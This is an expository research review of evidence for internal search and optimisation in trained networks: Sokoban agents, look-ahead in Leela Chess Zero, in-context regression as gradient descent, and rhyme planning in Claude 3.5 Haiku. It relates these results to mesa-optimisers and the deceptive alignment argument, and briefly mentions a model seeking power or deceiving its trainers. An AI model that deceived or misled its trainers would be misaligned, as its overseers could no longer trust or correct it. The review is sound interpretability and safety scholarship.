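Taufeeque and colleagues say their 2025 work "answers, in the affirmative," the question of whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. "Agentic" means that the network acts in pursuit of a goal rather than only making predictions. They argue that the network has both an internal planning process and a learned value function.

The case for search in this network is strong. The network represents several candidate paths for the same box. Its kernels encode where a push moves a box and where a wall prevents one, so it predicts outcomes at least in part. One path suppresses the other, and the path that remains determines the agent's moves. This meets the 2024 study's definition of search. Researchers found both the alternative paths and the weights through which one suppresses the other, which they had not found in the maze and tree networks.

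It is less certain that the network has a value function. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a Q function, which gives the expected future reward for taking an action in a given state. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles negative activation, and both spread along the paths. The activation for "down" at the box's square therefore depends on what lies further along the path, and the network usually chooses the direction with the highest activation.

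A true Q function for this game would fall by 0.1 for each extra step. The path channels, whose activations select the path, do not record its length, so they leave out this part of the training reward. The network has an output, the estimate v, that is trained to include the step penalty, and the researchers think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. Although v is the internal quantity closest to the training reward, it does not select the path. It is used to adjust the weights during training, and a separate output chooses the moves.

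The missing step cost does not by itself count against the claim, because a mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. If the network's objective were just to get boxes onto targets by passable routes, the omission would be a harmless difference of this kind.

The race between paths is a more serious problem. An objective function should give an option the same score however it came up. In the experiment with paths of 13 and 7 squares, the same path won or lost depending on how much of the other one the researchers had already written in. The preference for short paths comes from the speed at which paths grow, and there is no length score that a researcher could find and change. The winner-takes-all mechanism also has fixed biases. In the level with two equally good paths, "down" won partly because its kernels are stronger than those for "right".

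A defender can reply that gradient descent and the two-route planner need not store an objective as a separate quantity either. Hubinger suggested on AXRP that any criterion a search uses to select counts as an objective. If so, the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective includes whatever the race favours.

On the stricter reading, the evidence is mixed. The network represents the targets and obstacles explicitly, and changing the sign of the activation at a wall changed the plan, but it does not represent its preference for short paths in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues never specified how much of an objective a system has to represent, so these experiments cannot settle whether the network qualifies. The experiments do establish that model-free training can produce a search. That claim is less disputed, and it matters more to anyone who doubted that networks would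 learn to search without a built-in planner.

The distinction matters for predicting what the network will do. If the path channels were its complete objective, it would not favour short paths over long ones, but in ordinary play it does. Nor can we predict its behaviour by assuming it always takes the shortest path, because it takes a longer one when that path has a head start. To test the part of the objective that does seem explicit, researchers could rewrite only the channels that mark the targets and see whether the network builds new paths around the walls to the false location and pushes a box there.

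## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead that does not always decide the move

Researchers trained the Sokoban networks to study planning, whereas developers built Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, to win chess games. It is among the strongest chess programs in the world. Leela includes a hand-written tree search, so the program as a whole searches. Its neural network can also pick a move without the tree search, in a single forward pass, so whether the network itself searches is a separate question.

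### A network that learned from a search

The network takes in a chess position and has two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The hand-written part is a Monte Carlo tree search that uses both. At each position in its tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

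where Q is the average of the value estimates below that move, P is the move's probability from the policy output, N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early. When it stops, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The program plays games against itself, and training adjusts the policy output to match the share of search visits that each move received. If 600 of 800 visits went to one knight move, the target for that move is 0.75. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version that learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

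Successful training would therefore produce a strong policy whether or not the network searches. Jenner and colleagues report that a bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs. But the policy alone, which uses a single pass through the network, plays worse than a hand-written search one move deep that tries every legal move and compares the value outputs for the resulting positions.

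### Three tests for look-ahead

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input, so every square has its own activations in every layer. It computes a move's score from the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves in the activations at the squares those moves involve.

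To test this, they needed positions that rules of thumb were unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, a knight moves to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

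The first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly different board by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to less than 10% but hardly affected the small network, so that the difference was one a simple rule would overlook. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move,

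ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged only 0.55. The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable importance, and the researchers are unsure why.

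The second test concerned one attention head, labelled L12H12 for its layer and number. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links that can carry information from one square to another. In this head, information often moves from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting that single link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

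Jenner and colleagues also found 78 attention heads that link squares according to how a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they took the heads for the piece that would stand on the third move's target square and blocked what those heads carried away from that square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet, although the heads probably serve simpler purposes too.

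The third test was a probe for the third move's target square. It gave each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h₁),

plus a constant, where h_y holds the activations at y, h₁ holds those at the first move's target square, and U and V are the weights that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is its prediction. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, whereas the same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 15% of the time.

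Together, the tests are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary games, because the filter selected positions likely to require it. The filter also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the puzzles that passed the filter, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of the filtered puzzles, where cutting the special link in L12H12 had less effect than cutting the other 4,095 links, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

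### One line of play or several

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's square had a clear effect in many kinds of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, because patching its square had a small effect and a probe predicted it only slightly better than on a random network. L12H12 also carries information from these later squares to the first move's square. It matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines.

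Representing one good line counts as look-ahead, but not as search under the definition that Taufeeque and colleagues used for Sokoban in 2024. For example, a person who recognises a familiar mating pattern can foresee all its moves without considering an alternative. Jenner and colleagues likewise reserve "search" for comparing several lines and state that they did not test for it. They also kept only puzzles with one clearly best line, which made alternatives hard to find.

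To study alternative lines, Cruz selected puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela also had to give each of the next two moves in that line at least 70%. Only 609 of more than 4 million puzzles met these and some further conditions. Cruz then patched the squares of one line (B) and measured the effect on the other (A). Patching the first-move square of line B consistently made the first move of line A more likely, and patching the third-move square of line B often did too.

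The first of these results is nearly automatic, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. If A and B are the only serious options and have equal scores, lowering B's score by 1 raises A's probability from 50% to 73%, even though the computation of A has not changed. The result for the third move is more informative because it suggests that the support for B's first move depends partly on how line B continues, while the network also represents line A.

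L12H12 appeared to handle the two lines independently. This is compatible with calling the process search, since the two-route planner also computes each total separately and compares them only at the end. Leela's output could provide the comparison, because it turns all the scores into probabilities and the highest one determines the move.

The evidence that the network evaluates lines is weaker. In a search, a first move's score should rise or fall with the value of the position at the end of its line. The patching results show that the score depends on information about the third move, but that information might only indicate that a pattern is present. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A further test could use pairs of positions in which the same three moves win a rook in one and only a pawn in the other. If the network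 evaluates lines, patching the third-move square's activations from the rook position into the pawn position should raise the first move's score there.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), asked whether the network plays the move that its look-ahead supports. They read a policy from every layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the normal policy output. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the move the network would choose if its computation stopped at that layer.

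Policies read from later layers play better. In a tournament among them, the policy read from the input was rated 351, rising to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after the second-to-last layer. The full network was rated 2,268. The preferred move can change several times between layers. In one puzzle with a mate in two, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a rook move. The final output gives the correct move, a knight sacrifice, a probability of 88%.

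In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. In every forgotten puzzle, the network could therefore finish the winning line after the first move was played, even though it did not choose that move itself.

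Among the forgotten solutions, 87.3% of the lines include a sacrifice, and 76.9% of the correct moves are checks. In 68.3% of cases the network chooses a quiet move instead. Checkmate ends 45.6% of the lines, and about half of those are mates in two.

The same three tests gave similar results in these positions, which suggests that the network still looks ahead in them. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one mate in two, this reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, though probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

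A correct move could still lead in a middle layer for a simpler reason. The early and middle layers favour aggressive moves in general, and the solutions to these puzzles are mostly checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the solution still led after the second-to-last layer. They cut different links and counted how often the solution lost its lead there:

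| What the researchers cut | Solution lost its lead |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. They show that many of the solutions depended on look-ahead, but others may have ranked first because the network generally rates checks and captures highly.

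In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution still leads after the last layer's attention step and loses its lead only in the feed-forward step that follows. That step processes each square separately, so it can only reweigh information that earlier steps have already brought to the square.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training objective caused the forgetting. They ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle to see what policy target it would have set. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which ranked first in 99.4% of the puzzles, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have carried over a preference for safe moves that works well in more typical positions.

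In actual play, the hand-written search usually corrects the mistake. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the program plays the correct first move, depending on how many positions the search may evaluate and which layer supplies the policy.

| Positions evaluated | Policy from last layer | Policy from second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
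| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The last layer makes these solutions harder to find, but it helps on the solved puzzles. Without it, the network's first choice is right in only 76.7% of them.

### Steering against safe play

To find out what replaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer prefers. They used the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. For a term c, a layer's preference is

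Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where the sum runs over the legal moves m and π(m) is the probability the layer gives to m. In 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess programs, the early and middle layers leaned towards attack. The late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then tested whether this shift causes the loss. On ordinary positions, they calculated the direction v in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. While the network worked on a puzzle, they pushed its activations h the opposite way at every square,

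h′ = h − 0.5 · n · v,

where v has length 1 and n is the average length of h at that layer. They chose the term, the layer and the strength 0.5 on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Applied after the second-to-last layer, the change raised the share of these that the network solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. On forgotten puzzles that had played no part in the choice, it recovered 71.7%. Random directions did much less.

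This is strong evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the loss, but weaker evidence that the recovered moves came from look-ahead. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Puzzle solutions often involve an attack, so a network that is more willing to attack will do better on them.

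Another experiment answers part of this objection. Steering at layer 2 instead, using a related term, recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The correct move's probability changed little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the last layer. The steering had mainly weakened the final override rather than strengthened the solution beforehand. A more direct test would cut the look-ahead links while steering. Recovered solutions should then disappear if they depend on look-ahead and remain if they come from a general preference for attacking moves.

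### Affecting the output and deciding it

In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead affects the output but does not decide the move. Cutting the link in L12H12 lowers the probability of the winning move, but the network plays a different move even without the cut. The route-finding program that avoided the crowds was a similar case.

Control of the output is therefore a separate criterion for recognising an internal optimiser. A change in log odds after an intervention shows that a process contributes to the choice. To show that it decides the choice, researchers have to compare its result with the network's output on many inputs, including ones where other influences favour a different answer. The Sokoban results come closer to showing this, because edits to the path channels usually changed the agent's move.

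Someone who found the look-ahead in Leela and assumed that the network always plays the move the look-ahead supports would be wrong on 8,648 of the 32,249 solved and forgotten puzzles, or 27%. This is not an error rate for ordinary chess, because both sets contain only difficult puzzles and exclude those that no layer solved. Inferring the network's objective from the look-ahead alone would lead to wrong predictions in the positions where a bold move wins.

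### Whether the override is part of the evaluation

A defender of the view that Leela searches can reply that the apparent override is part of the search, since a search generates options and rejects most of them. On this account, the middle layers generate a sacrifice as a candidate, the last layer evaluates and rejects it, and the network has searched with a faulty evaluation. King safety and threats are standard terms in hand-written evaluation functions for chess programs. The last layer also improves the network's play overall, as an evaluation step should.

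In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. The researchers obtained these values by playing each move on the board and running the network again, so the comparison is between two later forward passes. It doesn't show that the network had correctly compared the moves in the original pass and still chose the wrong one.

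In that original pass, the value output's average estimates before the solution are 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the solution, the win estimate rises to 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues show that the low figure is consistent with the network's own policy, since the average win estimate over all legal moves, weighted by the probability of playing each, is 23.0%. However, the value output learned from games in which the tree search picked the moves, and that search nearly always finds the solution, so a pass that evaluated the winning line correctly should have produced a much higher estimate. This favours the defender's reading, in which the network represents the line but misjudges it.

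The checkmates are evidence against that reading. When a line ends in mate, the opponent's threats no longer matter, so there is nothing left to evaluate. If the last layer marks down a sacrifice that leads to mate in two, it may be responding to the sacrifice itself and not to the final position, which would make it a heuristic rather than an evaluation of the line. The success of steering fits this explanation, since a single fixed direction, calculated without reference to any particular line, recovered most of the solutions. But it also fits a crude evaluation, because lowering the weight of one term in an evaluation function would have a similar effect.

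Reading the value output layer by layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did for the policy, would provide some evidence. If the estimated probability of a win were high after the second-to-last layer and fell in the last one, the last layer would have overridden a correct evaluation. If it were low throughout, the network would have found the line by look-ahead without evaluating it correctly.

A more decisive experiment would use pairs of positions in which the same sacrifice looks equally risky but leads to mate in only one. The altered boards from the patching tests could supply many such pairs, because researchers chose them to spoil the winning move for reasons that a simple network does not detect. The experiment would measure how much the last layer lowers the sacrifice's score in each position. If it lowers the score much less when the line ends in mate, its adjustment depends on the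 outcome of the line, and the defender is right to count it as part of the evaluation. If it lowers both scores by the same amount, the adjustment depends on how the sacrifice looks, and any search in the network has finished before the last layer acts.

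## In-context regression: gradient descent or weighted averaging

Researchers who look for evaluation in Leela have to infer it from its effects, because nobody can write down the full calculation that a good chess move requires. Linear regression, which fits a line to examples, is much simpler. Mathematicians know the best answer and several algorithms that reach it, so researchers can compare a network with each algorithm step by step.

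Regression is a standard test of in-context learning, in which a transformer picks up a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The input consists of pairs of numbers (x, y) followed by a new x, and the network has to predict the missing y. After the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), an x of 3 should give 6, because y is twice x. Each training input follows a different rule, so the network cannot memorise a single rule and has to infer each one from the pairs during the forward pass.

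*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer performs in-context regression by gradient descent, the same kind of algorithm that trained it. If so, the transformer contains an optimiser whose objective is to reduce the error on the examples.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

Take the model y = wx, start with w = 0, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors on the examples:

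L(w) = ½ Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)².

A gradient step of size η replaces w with

w + η Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ.

With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0, which predicts 3.0 for x = 3. The remaining errors on the two examples are 1 and 2, so the second step adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5 to w, which raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each further step halves the distance to the exact fit, w = 2, which predicts 6.

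An attention head can do the same arithmetic. It compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each other position, and uses the results to weight the values stored there. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax first turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the raw products. Let each example's key be xᵢ and its value be its current error, yᵢ − w xᵢ, and let the query be the new x. Scaled by η, the head's output is

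η Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)(xᵢ · x),

which is exactly how much a gradient step changes the prediction for x. The network never stores w itself. At the examples' own positions, the layer replaces the labels 2 and 4 with the remaining errors 1 and 2, and a second layer can take the next step from there.

### The same prediction without gradient descent

The first prediction can also be written as 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) × 3, or 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4. This is a weighted sum of the labels, where each label's weight is 0.1 times the product of its x and the new x. If that product measures similarity, the network is giving more weight to examples that resemble the new case. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and it involves no objective or search.

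No experiment could decide whether a single layer performs gradient descent or weighted averaging, because both descriptions refer to the same multiplications. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence, but argue that the weighted-averaging (or smoothing) view is limited because it comes from looking at a single layer.

Adding layers does help, but the second prediction is still a weighted sum of the labels, 0.45 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.5, and so is the exact answer, 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6. After one step, the weight on the first label depends only on its own x and the new x, while after two steps it also depends on the other example. If the second pair were (3, 6), the first label's weight would be 0.3 instead of 0.45, a change that a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs could not produce.

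The equivalence also works in the other direction. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) start from a known result about linear layers trained by gradient descent. Training only ever adds corrections to the layer's initial weights W₀, so its output for an input q is

W₀q + Σ vₜ (xₜ · q),

where xₜ is the layer's input at training step t and vₜ is the error signal at that step, scaled by the learning rate. This is linear attention over the whole training history. Nobody would conclude that the training was not gradient descent, so the fact that a prediction can be written as a weighted sum is no evidence against an optimiser. What matters is how the terms arose. In training, each vₜ depends on the weights that the earlier steps produced.

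### What training produces

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks and found that its predictions agreed almost perfectly with the construction's on 10,000 new tasks. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a network using the average of the two sets had the same loss as either.

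The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent. When the researchers widened the range of the inputs, the layer's loss rose just as the loss of a gradient step did. Larger inputs can make a gradient step overshoot. If every number in the worked example were five times larger, giving the pairs (5, 10) and (10, 20), a step of size 0.1 would take w from 0 to 25, far past the correct value of 2. This shared failure is better evidence of a shared method than success on ordinary inputs, which many methods achieve.

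Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, replacing each x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where X holds the inputs of all the examples. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to fit a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all, which makes the match less surprising. The match also got worse far from the training range.

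In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to the way language models learn. They trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, where each item was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. The matrix was fixed within a sequence and drawn at random for each new one. Probes showed that the first layer copied each item to the next position, in effect assembling the example pairs that the network had not been given.

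Later layers seemed to fit a model to those examples. Probes for the next item became more accurate with each layer and as the sequence went on. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell along almost the same curves as the errors of three and seven steps of an algorithm the researchers had derived in advance. They had tuned the algorithm's settings to predict well rather than to imitate the transformer, so the agreement is more impressive than a fitted match would be.

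That algorithm improves on plain gradient descent by preconditioning, which means rescaling the problem so that one step goes further. It multiplies the current input by an approximation of

(SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹,

where S holds the earlier items and 1/λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. In the worked example, this amounts to dividing by 1² + 2² = 5. A step of size 1/5 takes w straight from 0 to 2. Most of the layers therefore go into approximating the inverse, and one gradient step does the rest. The probes suggested that trained networks improve the inverse and the prediction at the same time.

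The 2023 experiments also tested weighted averaging in its usual form. Earlier research had explained in-context learning by induction heads, which find the earlier items most similar to the current one and average whatever came after them. The weights come from a softmax and add up to 1, so a weighted average of the labels 2 and 4 can never be 6. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. When the items had many dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss, even though induction heads need the softmax to pick out the best match. Such averaging also gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, while least squares, the method that minimises the squared error exactly, does not. These results are strong evidence against similarity-based averaging in these networks, but weaker evidence for gradient descent,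 because other methods also approach the least-squares answer.

A direct test would edit the intermediate solution. After the first step in the worked example, the examples' positions hold the errors 1 and 2, and the prediction is 3. A researcher could change these to their values for w = 3, which are errors of −1 and −2 and a prediction of 9. A second gradient step would then lower the prediction to 7.5. If the researcher changed only the prediction to 9, the next layer would raise it to 10.5, because that layer calculates its update from the errors, not the prediction. A network that computed its answer directly from the original pairs would show neither effect. The main experiments in the two papers compare weights, losses and probe readings and replace layers, but do not include this edit.

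### Newton's method and closed formulas

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) agree that transformers optimise, but in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* they argue that the algorithm is closer to Newton's method. This method repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S, the sum of the products of the inputs with themselves:

M → 2M − MSM.

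In the worked example, S is 5 and w is 10M, since 2×1 + 4×2 = 10. If M starts at 0.1, the successive predictions for x = 3 are:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 2nd | 4.500 | 4.500 |
| 3rd | 5.250 | 5.625 |
| 4th | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Newton's method and gradient descent give the same estimates in the first two rows, so only later steps can distinguish them. Newton's third estimate equals gradient descent's fourth, and its fourth equals gradient descent's eighth.

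Fu and colleagues trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on regression and fitted a new output stage to each layer to see what the network could predict at that depth. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three updates of Newton's method. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match the transformer's progress across layers, and hundreds to match some single layers. The transformer also performed well on data that varied much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent severely but hardly affects Newton's method.

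This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but it does not establish that the layers run Newton's updates. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run Newton's method using one layer per update, but each trained layer advances by about three updates, so the proof does not describe what the trained layers do. Fu and colleagues also report in a footnote a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. Since the algorithm in the 2023 paper approximates the same inverse, the two camps now disagree more about what to call the network's computation than about what it is.

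A third account needs no iteration. For a line with an intercept, the least-squares prediction at x is

ȳ + (C / V)(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the examples, C is their covariance and V is the variance of the inputs. The worked example gives 3 + (0.5 / 0.25) × 1.5 = 6. Attention multiplies and adds but does not divide. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, had layer normalisation do the division. This standard operation divides a list of numbers by their spread, and the construction makes the spread proportional to V.

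Hagiwara then trained a small two-layer network ten times and checked whether the normalisation was dividing by V. The correlation between the reciprocal of the actual divisor and 1/V was above 0.9 in only two runs. In the most accurate run it was 0.51, so that network probably used another mechanism. Hagiwara also notes that two layers may be too few for enough gradient steps, which would make the comparison unfair to gradient descent. Networks with the same design and kind of training data appear to reach similar accuracy by different methods, so transformers may not all use the same one.

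### Where the dispute stands

When a single linear layer is trained, its weights match the gradient-descent algorithm that people have constructed. Hagiwara's 2026 statement that it was still unclear whether training produces such algorithms is therefore too pessimistic for this case. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) also proves that, for data meeting a certain condition, training leads a one-layer linear transformer to implement one step of gradient descent. That step recovers the true pattern in the data only if the data meet a stricter condition, so a network can learn the algorithm and still predict badly.

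In deeper networks, the question remains open. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that a linear transformer with many layers performs preconditioned gradient descent if most of its weights are restricted to zero, but the result depends heavily on that restriction. There is also evidence that models with similar average errors can use different methods. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that examples designed to mislead a transformer transferred poorly to classical regression algorithms, and even to other transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. The same examples would mislead any two exact implementations of least squares.

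Researchers have identified the mechanism most clearly in a single layer, which takes one step and never improves on the result. Calling it an optimiser therefore means less than it would for a deep network. Deep networks improve an answer repeatedly, but nobody has established which algorithm they use.

The question is harder still to answer for language models, because their inputs are words and nobody knows what loss they would be minimising. Fu and colleagues describe two studies that reached opposite conclusions. Dai and colleagues found that language models learning from examples in a prompt behave like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, while Shen and colleagues argued that real language models do not learn in context this way. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues call for more work outside their controlled setting.

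### A network with a solver built in

Researchers could check their methods on a language model that certainly solves regression problems. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built one with up to a billion parameters. At every word, each of its attention heads finds the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σ ζᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ),

where the kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values so far, ζᵢ reduces the influence of older ones, and the last term keeps Φ small. The code calls a standard solver, the conjugate gradient method, which repeats its steps until the error is small enough.

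If the worked example's pairs are the keys and values, the weights are equal and the last term is negligible, the solver divides the query, 3, by 5 to get 0.6. The head then outputs (2×1 + 4×2) × 0.6 = 6. With zero solver steps, the query stays at 3 and the output is 30, because the layer is then ordinary linear attention. The output is a weighted sum of the values even when the solver runs, so the description "weighted sum" also fits a network whose code contains an optimiser.

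Researchers can calibrate their tests by varying the number of solver steps. A probe or intervention meant to detect internal optimisation should give a positive result when the solver runs and a negative one when it takes no steps. A test that passes may still fail on optimisers produced by training, which may be spread over many layers and have no clear boundaries.

MesaNet is not a mesa-optimiser in the original sense, because its designers wrote the solver. Training determines only the keys, the values and a few settings, which define the problem the solver is applied to. At the sizes tested, MesaNet predicted text better than other recurrent networks. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues treated the success of an earlier version of MesaNet's layer as evidence that ordinary transformers approximate the same calculation. That inference is weak, because an exact solver could help with these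 tasks even if ordinary transformers approach them differently.

### Optimisation without agency

Even if a transformer fits its examples by gradient descent, it may seem a poor example of the mesa-optimisers people fear. It adjusts a line to fit some numbers, and the effects of its predictions play no part in that process. Seeking power or deceiving its trainers would serve an objective about the world, but would not improve the fit of a line.

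The usual reply is that the definition by Hubinger and colleagues never required agency, since it also covers the gradient descent that trains networks. The reply is correct about what the word means, but it doesn't answer the objection's point about danger, which is also correct. So the 2023 paper's claim that these networks are a toy model of mesa-optimisation is much narrower than the claim about an agentic mesa-optimiser in Sokoban.

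Another objection concerns the definition itself. Gradient descent is already a borderline case of search, and the attention layer cannot be set to minimise anything but the squared error. Minimising the sum of the absolute errors would take a different calculation, in which the first step is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3.

But a definition that required such a setting would also exclude MesaNet and a hand-written program for minimising squared error, since neither can switch to another kind of loss. Part of the objective does come from the prompt. If the prompt contains (1, −2) and (2, −4), the same layer moves w towards −2. The network can therefore be retargeted to new data, though not to a new measure of error.

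The regression results lend little direct support to the argument about deceptive alignment, because an objective built from one prompt does not last beyond that prompt. However, training appears to have found several internal optimisation algorithms in small networks on synthetic tasks. This weakens one reason for dismissing the argument, which is that training would never find such an algorithm because simpler solutions would always be enough.

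## Rhyming in language models: information present and information used

Rhyming verse has a requirement that is easy to check, although most text has no best answer that researchers can calculate, as a regression problem does. The second line of a couplet has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the words before it have to make sense. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) per forward pass. It could choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it in advance and write towards it.

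Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the difference between information present and information used inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To trace how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers trained a stand-in for part of it, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn made "rabbit" more likely as the last word. The researchers had expected the model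 to improvise.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Steering the planned word at other positions had no effect on the ending. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It often wrote a different line to lead up to that word. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow's "verdant green".

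Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their stand-in for the model may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may not always plan. They also say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

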